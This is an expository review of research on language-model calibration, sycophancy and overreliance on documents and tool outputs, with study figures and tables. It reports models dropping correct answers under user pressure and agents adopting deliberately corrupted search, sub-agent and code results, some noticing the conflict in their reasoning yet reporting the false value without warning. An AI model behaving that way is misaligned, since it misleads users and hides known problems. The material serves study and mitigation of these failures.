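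Models' estimates of what they can do can still be badly wrong at the limits of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 problems that proved suitable averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by estimating 50% every time.

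The model was much better at ranking the problems (AUROC 0.714) than at estimating its chance of solving each one. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, these figures are rough. The method also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because choosing problems by the model's own estimates tends to select the ones it overrated. And the model was predicting whether it would find a proof, not judging a proof it had already written. The researchers could check any proof it found by computer, so they didn't need to rely on its confidence.

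### When confidence can set self-trust

A model's confidence is good enough to use as the starting point for the odds rule when someone has tested the model on many similar questions and corrected the numbers. Arithmetic and short factual questions about settled subjects are good candidates for this. A developer can replace each level of confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that level. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an 80% to 89% chance of solving each of eight of the mathematical problems and solved three, so the corrected figure would be 38%, although eight problems are too few to rely on.

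Even corrected confidence numbers may do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". If it marks 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones "sure", its AUROC is 0.65, the best that confidence stated in words achieved in the four models that didn't reason first. Its sure answers are then right 88% of the time and its unsure ones 67%. When a source contradicted it, the model would treat the two kinds of answer differently only if the source's reliability fell between those figures. If it marked 85% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones "sure", its AUROC would be 0.85, the score of the Mistral probe on trivia. Its sure answers would be right 96% of the time and its unsure ones only 41%, so it could firmly defend its sure answers and readily give up its unsure ones.

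Confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of about 0.7, can still help an assistant decide which answers to look up first, even if they can't justify refusing a correction. If a model's stated percentages haven't been tested on similar questions, it shouldn't rely on them to hold firm against a user with plausible grounds for objecting.

None of the four readings can detect a change in the world after training. Suppose tests on older questions show that a model is right 95% of the time when it names an officeholder with high confidence. Given the 20% to 25% chance that the finance minister has left since the cutoff, the model should be 71% to 76% confident in the name. It should then accept a correction from a user who is right about such things 90% of the time. If it started from 95%, it would wrongly keep the old name.

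## What do models do when a user says they are wrong?

Language models often give up correct answers when a user objects. Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on open-ended tasks for replies that matched the user's views, gave way to the user's factual claims or copied the user's mistakes, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. Such replies were common, and Sharma's team traced them partly to human raters' preference for agreement, according to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026). In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), by Yao, Parihar and colleagues, reports that chat models in such studies have dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model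 and the wording.

This sycophancy is usually explained by preference training, which teaches models to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues propose that models instead treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. If models seek approval, a user's claim should sway them more than the same claim from anyone else, and their replies should depend on whether the user will see them. Models that overweight evidence should also be swayed by claims from other sources, especially reliable ones.

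### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. When a model answered a question correctly, they asked the question again with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model rated most likely. The models could reply only with a letter, which may matter because reply length can affect how often a model corrects itself.

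The extra sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance of the user, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another version, a lookup tool returned the wrong answer. The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. Tool results were especially persuasive, and most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. Models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than an acquaintance's, which does fit the approval explanation.

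A second test told models that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as they should, but this doesn't show that they moved by the right amount. Suppose a model is 90% confident in one of ten options and spreads the other 10% evenly, so its answer is 81 times as likely as any other. The source then names a different option. If mistaken sources choose wrong options at random, a source that is right half the time multiplies the odds of that option against the model's answer by 9. The model's answer is still 9 times as likely, so the model should keep it. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 81, which makes the two options equally likely.

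Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user and another source gave different wrong answers. For example, a prompt might say that a university professor chose one option and that the user believed another. The researchers then swapped the options so that neither speaker always had the more tempting one. When models changed their answers, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A model that was mainly trying to please the user would choose the user's option more often.

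### Changing who will see the reply

In another experiment, the prompt said either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both versions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both versions. The models had registered the instruction about who would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues checked this by asking them who would receive the reply, and by having them choose between an option that earned points only if the user received it and one that always earned a fixed number.

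This is good evidence that the models were not working out how to please their reader in each reply. It is weaker evidence about how they came to defer to users, since an assistant that learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement might keep agreeing when no user is watching.

### Resisting users and accepting corrections

Models that resisted suggestions from users also tended to resist those from credible sources. Opus 5 accepted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. On half the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Opus 5 therefore accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the false suggestions from users and at least 96% of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between users and credible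 sources, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

Shapira and colleagues then tried two standing instructions against sycophancy. The gentler one told models to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. The more forceful one told them to treat those claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer just because the user pushed back. Both instructions mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. Across all the interventions tested, those that reduced sycophancy more also tended to reduce models' willingness to follow credible sources more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the four leading models and 0.90 in two small open ones.

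The gentler instruction had other drawbacks in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models. It reduced how often the model gave in to users from 57% to 22%, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, an older set of academic questions, from 57% to 36%, even though no user was objecting. When users offered even a vague reason, such as that the question's wording ruled out the other options, the model still gave in 79% of the time, down from 90%.

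Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, found similar drawbacks when models could also answer "Uncertain". They put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries to Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with reasoning switched on and off. They asked each question on its own, then with a user's stated belief, and then with the same belief and an instruction not to agree with the user unless the facts supported it. The models gave 364,941 replies in total.

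DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "Uncertain" when the user stated a false belief. A test that counted only agreement with the user would miss the answers that changed to "Uncertain". Measuring only accuracy can also miss harmful changes. Doubao with reasoning gave about 63% correct answers with or without the false belief, but with it, wrong answers rose from 21% to 31% while uncertain ones fell from 16% to 6%.

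Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a right answer to "Uncertain". It also made them more likely to switch from "Uncertain" to the user's false belief, which Qwen did on 56% of the questions it had initially answered "Uncertain".

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after Liu and colleagues added the instruction.

| Model | Reasoning | User's belief is false | User's belief is true |
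|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 51.7 → 54.4 | 57.0 → 55.9 |
| Qwen | On | 56.1 → 63.3 | 71.0 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek | Off | 47.4 → 47.3 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
| DeepSeek | On | 54.8 → 51.6 | 63.9 → 57.2 |
| Doubao | Off | 42.1 → 37.8 | 52.7 → 42.5 |
| Doubao | On | 63.0 → 58.5 | 73.1 → 69.5 |

The instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen with reasoning by 7.2 percentage points when users were wrong and lowered it by 6.6 points when they were right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than 48% of users' stated beliefs were false. DeepSeek and Doubao gained no accuracy in either case.

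An uncertain answer is usually better than a wrong one, though. Under scoring that deducts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for an uncertain one, the instruction raised the score of Doubao, run without reasoning, from 20.5 to 25.5 per 100 questions when users were wrong, and lowered it from 37.2 to 32.3 when they were right. The warning about agreeing may not account for all of the extra uncertainty, because its prompt was also the only one that explained when to answer "Uncertain".

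### Objections with and without another answer

A user who writes "No, it's 418" rejects the model's answer and proposes another. Tran separated the two by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions and then continuing each conversation in several ways. The model got 119 right at first.

| User's next message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
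| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Objects without proposing an answer | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |

When a user said the model was wrong without suggesting another answer, the model's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. The model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. Tran compares the effect to added randomness.

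When the user simply stated an answer, the model was almost as easy to mislead as to correct. It corrected 70% of its mistakes when given the right answer, but abandoned 65% of its correct answers when given a wrong one. When the user also said that it was wrong, it corrected 80% of its mistakes and abandoned only 25% of its correct answers. It is not clear why the objection helped. Microsoft's Phi-4 did better still. When users objected and proposed an answer, it corrected roughly five in six of its mistakes and abandoned about 6% of its correct answers. A proposed answer gives a model something to check, since it can sometimes recognise a right answer that it failed to recall.

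Tran found the same general pattern in other open models and on other sets of questions. Stating the right answer always corrected at least four times as many mistakes as asking again or agreeing. These were mostly small models giving short answers without reasoning, so the exact rates may not apply to leading assistants.

Tran then ran further tests on the 81 questions that Qwen still got wrong after a user had asked again. Asking repeatedly until the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When Tran let the model decline to answer, it declined 94% of these questions but also 62% of those it had answered correctly. Giving it the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the wrong answers, depending on the wording. A user who doubts the name of a finance minister will therefore usually do better to supply the name they have seen than to ask whether the model is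 sure.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

If models are sycophantic because they give users' claims too much weight as evidence, the same parts of a model should support both deferring to users and learning from good sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by pruning, or setting selected parameters to zero.

They first collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to an unsupported claim or doubt from a user. For every weight they estimated how much less likely those replies would become without it. The estimate uses the model's loss on a reply, a number that rises as the reply becomes less likely. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by approximately

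−w × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores, out of billions. None of the examples they used to choose the weights involved an expert, a reference work or a tool.

Pruning reduced the rate at which Llama gave in to users from 57% to 38%, and Qwen's rate from 51% to 29%. It worked on new questions and on kinds of pressure not included in the examples. For example, when users challenged an answer Llama had given, the rate fell from 85% to 49%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Both models kept most of their general abilities, including the ability to work out what made-up labels meant from a few examples in the prompt.

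But pruning also made the models respond less to corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved a model's odds on the answer the claim named, using a logarithmic scale on which multiplying the odds by 9 counts as moving them twice as far as multiplying them by 3. After pruning, a reliable source's correction moved Llama 53% less and a user's false claim moved it 35% less, so pruning weakened useful corrections more than the sycophancy it was meant to remove. Qwen showed the reverse, with corrections moving it 25% less and false claims 42% less.

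The researchers also chose weights using only examples in which models followed reliable sources, and 30% to 39% of these matched the original selection. The match was 70% to 85% for weights chosen using new examples of sycophancy, and about 1% for weights chosen for recalling facts. Sycophancy and following reliable sources therefore share some weights, but many seem to be separate. The experiment covers two small models and can't show that the same is true of Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. Pruning had no consistent effect on flattery about users' work or on excessive agreement with their personal and moral judgments, which may have other causes.

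Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found more signs that deference to users and deference to sources are partly separate. They identified one pattern in a model's internal states that appeared when a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer, and another that appeared when a user claiming expertise endorsed one. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, removing the source pattern made the model follow false sources 78 percentage points less often but follow users slightly more often. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced deference to sources by 70 points and to users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced deference to users by 42 points and to sources by 11. It may therefore be possible to make a model less deferential to users without making it ignore good sources.

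### Approval or evidence?

A comparison in Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment supports the idea that models give too much weight to what users say. Before pruning, a user's false claim moved Llama 86% as far as the same kind of claim from a source the prompt called reliable, and moved Qwen 66% as far. If reliable sources are right 90% of the time and users are right half the time, then on a question with four options, the odds rule multiplies the odds on the named answer by 27 for the source and by 3 for the user. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the user's claim should move the model only a third as far.

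*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) offers some indirect support. Eight models judged whether replies on a debating forum would change the original poster's mind, and signs of credibility influenced the models more than they had influenced the posters.

Models also respond to things that aren't evidence. Yao and colleagues put the sentence "One of the listed options is B" before a question. That sentence gives no reason to think B is correct, but it moved small open models at least half as far towards B as a professor's endorsement did. Some of what looks like trust in a source may just be the effect of mentioning an answer.

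Yao and colleagues also tested five families of open models at different stages of training to see how deference develops. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers more for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong, so models can learn to defer to claims in a prompt without being rewarded for pleasing people. Later training kept almost all the main differences between sources.

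The tendency to give up an answer in conversation developed differently. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their correct answers. Every assistant built from them gave up more. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. This fits the approval explanation better, but rewards for pleasing raters can't be the whole cause. Tülu 3 gave in most after learning to imitate example replies, and preference training then made it give in less. OLMo 2 gave in more after each stage.

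The clearest evidence against a pure evidence account is that models abandon firmly held answers, which a user's bare assertion should rarely overturn under the odds rule. When a user replied "I think the answer is B", OLMo 2 abandoned every correct answer in the fifth it held most firmly, and finished versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because the models gave way regardless of how confident they had been.

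The two explanations are compatible, because approval can explain how a model learned to give users too much weight. Based on Shapira and colleagues' results, overweighting better explains how leading models treat a claim. This includes claims in follow-up messages, where credible sources still influenced the models more than users did. A learned habit of giving way better explains why the small open models drop firmly held answers. Training doesn't have to produce that habit, though. The finished version of Qwen2.5 7B gave up nearly all of its least firmly held answers when a user proposed a different one, but only about a quarter of its firmest.

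## When do models believe a document or a tool over their own knowledge?

A web page, a search result or a program's output can contradict a model's stored knowledge just as a user can. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and neither side should always win. Argentina's men's football team were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match should give way to a report of the result, although some models deny events they could not have learned about. Documents also contain mistakes, and a sentence giving London as the capital of Poland shouldn't change a model's answer. Both examples appear in a study of 31 open models by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), *Memory vs. Context?*

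### Why early studies seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that supported the right answer and replaced the key name with a wrong one. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the altered passages about 47% of the time but followed the fluent ones about 96% of the time.

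Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that swapping one name leaves other details that still fit the original. A passage that calls London the capital of Poland and then describes the Vistula gives a model some reason to doubt it. Jeripity Venkata's experiments didn't compare the two kinds of passage, but in a related result from Fouilhé and colleagues, all 31 models were more likely to give a false answer when a fluent passage supported it than when a single bare sentence stated it. The amount of text matters too. Chen and colleagues (2022) found that models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages to read.

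The ClashEval tests (2024) focused on cases where the model had been right and the context was wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClashEval related a model's reliance on false context to the size of the error and to the model's earlier confidence. The odds rule would use both, treating the size of the error as a clue to how reliable the source is.

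### The same passage under different instructions

Someone who asks what is in a contract or a novel wants an accurate account of it, whether or not its contents are true. A model that answers by repeating a false sentence from the document hasn't trusted it too much, because the model is describing the document rather than using it as evidence.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested how well models distinguish these uses. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings to find out what it consistently believed. They then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contrary passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party.

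When the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradictions made little difference. The trouble came when the instructions told a model which source to use. With instructions to answer only from its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave its own view 89.2% of the time beside a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% beside an absurd contrary passage and only 33.7% beside a plausible one. With instructions to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on ones it agreed with. So each source intruded when the model should have been using the other. (The original questions had more than one acceptable answer, so a model that abandoned its own view for the plausible passage had not necessarily adopted a falsehood.)

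Repeating a passage made models about as likely to follow it as adding an explanation did, even though repetition adds no evidence. Models that grade other models' answers have the opposite problem, giving too much weight to their own knowledge. In one case, GPT-4o only had to judge whether a reply about toothache matched the reference answer, "Yes". The reply said that people can treat toothache at home, but it also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong.

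Jeripity Venkata gave five models a question and a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. When told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. Some of the difference may be due to the warning.

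### Famous facts, obscure facts and wording

With no instruction about which source to use, the models in Jeripity Venkata's study accepted the false sentence almost every time. They resisted more when they had answered the question earlier in the conversation, especially if the subject was famous. The table shows how often they gave the false answer, with fame measured by visits to the subject's Wikipedia page.

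| Model | No earlier answer, obscure | No earlier answer, famous | Earlier answer visible, obscure | Earlier answer visible, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |

It is sensible for models to defer to a document more on obscure facts. They got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without one, so they probably knew little about many obscure subjects. But a single unsourced sentence should rarely change a model's answer about who directed a famous film. For Claude and GPT-5.5, it nearly always did unless their own answer was already on the page.

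The models therefore resisted partly because they saw their earlier answer, as Gemma did in the experiment on city latitudes. When Jeripity Venkata instead put the earlier answer in the user's message, as something the model had said, GPT-5.5 went back to accepting 98% of the false sentences. The prompt with the visible answer also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious.

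Fouilhé and colleagues tested models on false sentences such as "the capital of Poland is London", mostly about capitals but also about subjects such as athletes' sports and companies' founders. Larger models relied more on memory, though the pattern varied between model families. Of the 31 models, 17 clearly relied on memory more often for countries that people write about frequently. This effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because even the less discussed countries appeared often enough in their training data.

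The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this. Replacing the ordinary question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. A similar paragraph lowered that share in several newer models. Neither change affects what the capital of Poland is, so a test with only one wording can't measure how much a model trusts its memory in general.

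### Planting errors in tool results

In these experiments the researchers put the false text straight into the prompt. An agent searches for information itself and can search again if something seems wrong. Yang and colleagues tested whether this protects it from false information. They gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent (another language model that summarises documents on request) and a tool that runs Python code, and then corrupted the results.

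The adoption rate is how often a model carries a planted false claim into its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model can answer correctly without the tool, meaning it did so in at least two of three attempts.

For example, without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that the first animal to orbit the Earth was Laika, a dog that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Each model could then search the web with its own queries, but another model first rewrote the results to name Albert II, a monkey that an American rocket had carried into space in 1949 without reaching orbit. Further searches gave the same false answer. Several models then answered "Albert II", and each of those answers counted towards both rates.

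| Tool | Right without the tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate | Range of override rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 21.3% to 76.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.1% to 49.0% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% to 60.2% |

Some of these overrides may have been reasonable, because the models couldn't know that anyone had edited the results. Suppose search results agree on a particular wrong answer like this for one in 200 settled questions. A model that is 95% sure of Laika starts with odds of 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by 200 leaves a 9% chance that it is right, so it should switch. A model that is 99.9% sure starts with odds of 999 to 1, which fall to about 5 to 1, so it should keep its answer. The override rate doesn't distinguish these models, because a model with either level of confidence could get two of three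 attempts right. For Laika, though, 14 models that all know the answer should probably be close to 99.9% sure.

The figures in the table are for plausible errors, such as naming Olaf Scholz, who used to hold the post, as the German chancellor. When Yang and colleagues planted an invented name or an absurd number instead, the mean adoption rate in web search fell from 68.0% to 36.9%. It fell to 12.6% when they planted the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor. Models therefore take some account of plausibility, but they still sometimes adopt answers that no estimate of search reliability could justify.

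Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did somewhat better on a subset of 90 questions. They adopted plausible errors about half the time, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%. With so few questions, the differences between the four models mean little.

### Changing facts and stable ones

A model has good reason to trust search results over its memory when the answer can change, as with a question about a finance minister, and much less reason when the answer is fixed, as with a question about Laika, the Soviet space dog. Yang and colleagues used questions labeled by how quickly the answer changes. The adoption rate was 59.7% for answers that never change, 66.1% for slow-changing ones and 76.6% for fast-changing ones.

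But models also know fewer of the fast-changing answers. On questions they could answer without searching, the override rate was almost the same for all three kinds, at 53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%. Individual models differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash rightly had a lower override rate on facts that never change (17%) than on fast-changing ones (34%). GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 81% and 50%.

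Models adopted the sub-agent's false claims more often when they had less knowledge to check them against. One corrupted summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models, said that the design was built on convolution, an older technique. Models adopted false claims like this 24% of the time for well-known papers from before their training cutoffs and 55% of the time for papers published afterwards. With a new paper, a model can do little more than judge whether the summary makes sense.

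### The same number from a tool and from a user

The code executor ran the model's program correctly, and the experimenters then multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. A plausible error left the result between half and twice its correct size, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign. Among problems they could solve without the tool, models adopted the false result on 51% when the sign stayed the same and on 16% when it was reversed.

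A working Python interpreter is much more reliable than a model calculating without one, so a model is usually right to believe the interpreter when their answers differ slightly. It has more reason to doubt a result with a reversed sign, because it can often tell whether the answer should be positive before calculating it.

Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models the same false information in a user's message or under the heading "Context". For web search and the sub-agent, the source made little difference, though models adopted search results somewhat more often when they appeared under the heading. For calculations, models adopted 40.2% of false results from the executor, but only 3.8% of those under the heading and 1.8% of those from the user. On problems they could solve themselves, they adopted the user's false number 0.2% of the time.

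This is more resistance than models usually show to users, and it suggests they can do arithmetic while ignoring a wrong number beside it. If someone mentioned 418 while asking for 17 × 24, a model would probably still answer 408. But the prompt for the executor told models to use the tool to solve the problem, and some may have taken this as an instruction to report its output, so the comparison doesn't measure trust in tools alone.

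### Noticing a problem and passing it on

Models often noticed that something was wrong. Nearly all of them ran more code when the executor's output was corrupted than when it was correct. Two Qwen3 models provide their full reasoning. When they adopted a false result from the executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. The smaller model never warned the user in these cases, and the larger one did in 7% of them.

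Some of the conflicts it mentioned were about rounding or formatting, and a model can write down the correct value without believing it. Even so, these models had often produced the right answer themselves and then reported the tool's. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of answers containing a planted error from search or the executor came with a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

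Expressing doubt helps only if it changes what the model does next. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when its first step contained more hedging, because it still went on to follow the misleading evidence.

### Four ways to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues tried instructions, reliability labels, further training and direct changes to a model's internal states. They tested three instructions on six models: to weigh the tool's result against what the model already knew ("Compare"), to run one substantially different check whenever the two conflicted ("Verify"), and to report the conflict to the user ("Disclose"). Each cell in the table gives the adoption rate for plausible errors and, in brackets, accuracy when the tool worked properly.

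| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Compare reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models less likely to rely on good results. Nearly all of the lost accuracy in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model also received planted answers in only about half of its runs, down from 90%, so it had apparently begun answering from memory instead of searching. Verify did almost no harm and is the better default. It helped only a little in search, but the experiment limited its possible benefit because a different query still returned results with the same planted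 answer.

Labels had less effect. When models were told to consider them, marking every search result as low in reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while marking every result as high barely changed it (74.9%). Adoption was 71.5% with a numerical score of 0.10 and 73.7% with a score of 0.95. Models respond more strongly when a prompt states in words how often a source is right, so they may have been unable to interpret a bare score. Naming a source also lowered adoption slightly, by almost the same amount for Reuters (to 72.2%) as for Reddit (to 72.0%).

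Further training helped little at best, though Yang and colleagues used only a few hundred examples. Training models to prefer a reply that resisted a corrupted search result over one that adopted it worked best. It lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 83.1% to 78.4%, but also lowered its accuracy with correct search results from 92.8% to 91.1%. Rewarding right answers with both correct and corrupted results kept accuracy steady but slightly increased adoption in two of three models. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful examples raised adoption by 12 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 11. Training Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's word probabilities cut its accuracy with correct results from 93% to 73% or less.

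For the last approach, the researchers trained probes on the internal states of three models just after the code executor returned a result. The probes distinguished correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly (AUROCs of at least 0.993), even though the models had accepted both. The researchers then added the difference between the two internal states while a model worked on new problems. Adding a small amount lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted problems from 23% to 29%. Adding four times as much reduced its accuracy to 10% when the executor was working properly. In Gemma 4 31B, even the small amount lowered accuracy on corrupted problems, from 17% to 7%. The probes look more useful for triggering a check than for making the model more skeptical.

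### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a different kind of tool, a graph neural network. This program learns to make predictions about the members of a network from their features and links. The task was to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects, using its title, abstract and place in a citation network.

The two larger agents nearly always repeated the tool's prediction. Agreement rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The tool also offered a score designed to flag predictions likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest model made a single call without requesting the score.

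Agreement this high is sometimes justified. Without the tool, the 7-billion-parameter model was right on 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbours in the network, while the tool was right on 30% to 71%. With no other evidence, the model should have deferred to the tool. Part of the rise in agreement as models get larger also reflects competence, since the smallest model often failed to match the tool's answer, which lowered its accuracy.

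Deferring to the graph neural network lowered accuracy where the agent had a better method. For papers that mostly shared a subject with their neighbours, an agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the network. Switching to the neighbours whenever enough of them agreed raised accuracy on these papers to 83%, but lowered it on the others and left overall accuracy slightly worse. Wang and Vemuri's best rule for choosing between the methods achieved at most about a third of the gain that a perfect choice would have given. Much of the accuracy apparently lost by deferring was therefore unavoidable with the information the agent had.

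Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer planted errors. The trend in Wang and Vemuri's results seems to run the other way, but the model sizes in the two studies barely overlap. A model must be large enough to use a tool before it can defer to one, and at still larger sizes it may know enough to resist the tool's errors. Qwen3-235B still had an override rate of 66% in web search, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Reasoning before answering lowered that rate to 44%.

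### When a tool is worse than no tool

Agents can do worse with a misleading tool than with no evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that received correct information, misleading information or none, keeping the prompt and the available actions the same. For the misleading condition in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, they replaced each search result with paragraphs from other pages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer matches the right one. The calculator row gives the percentage of school-level maths problems solved.

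| Model and tool | Correct information | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The last column follows from the other three. If the scores with correct, absent and misleading information are C, N and M, the tool does more harm than good once the share of tasks on which it misleads exceeds

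(C − N) / (C − M)

GPT-4o would do better without a search tool that misled it on more than 21% of tasks, while Llama would benefit from one that misled it on up to 93%. A bad tool can do more harm to a model that knows more, so such a model should be quicker to stop using it.

An agent could score this low without believing everything it read. Under misleading feedback, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight allowed steps, so it was apparently still searching when it should have given up and answered from memory. Qwen scored 9.5 when the misleading results were closer to the topic, still well below the 22.3 it reached with no information. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were correct, its score rose to 39.1.

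Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. This helped Qwen somewhat but harmed Llama. When a model rejects a bad result, it has to rely on its own knowledge, and Llama scored only 2.9 that way.

### When a check can replace trust

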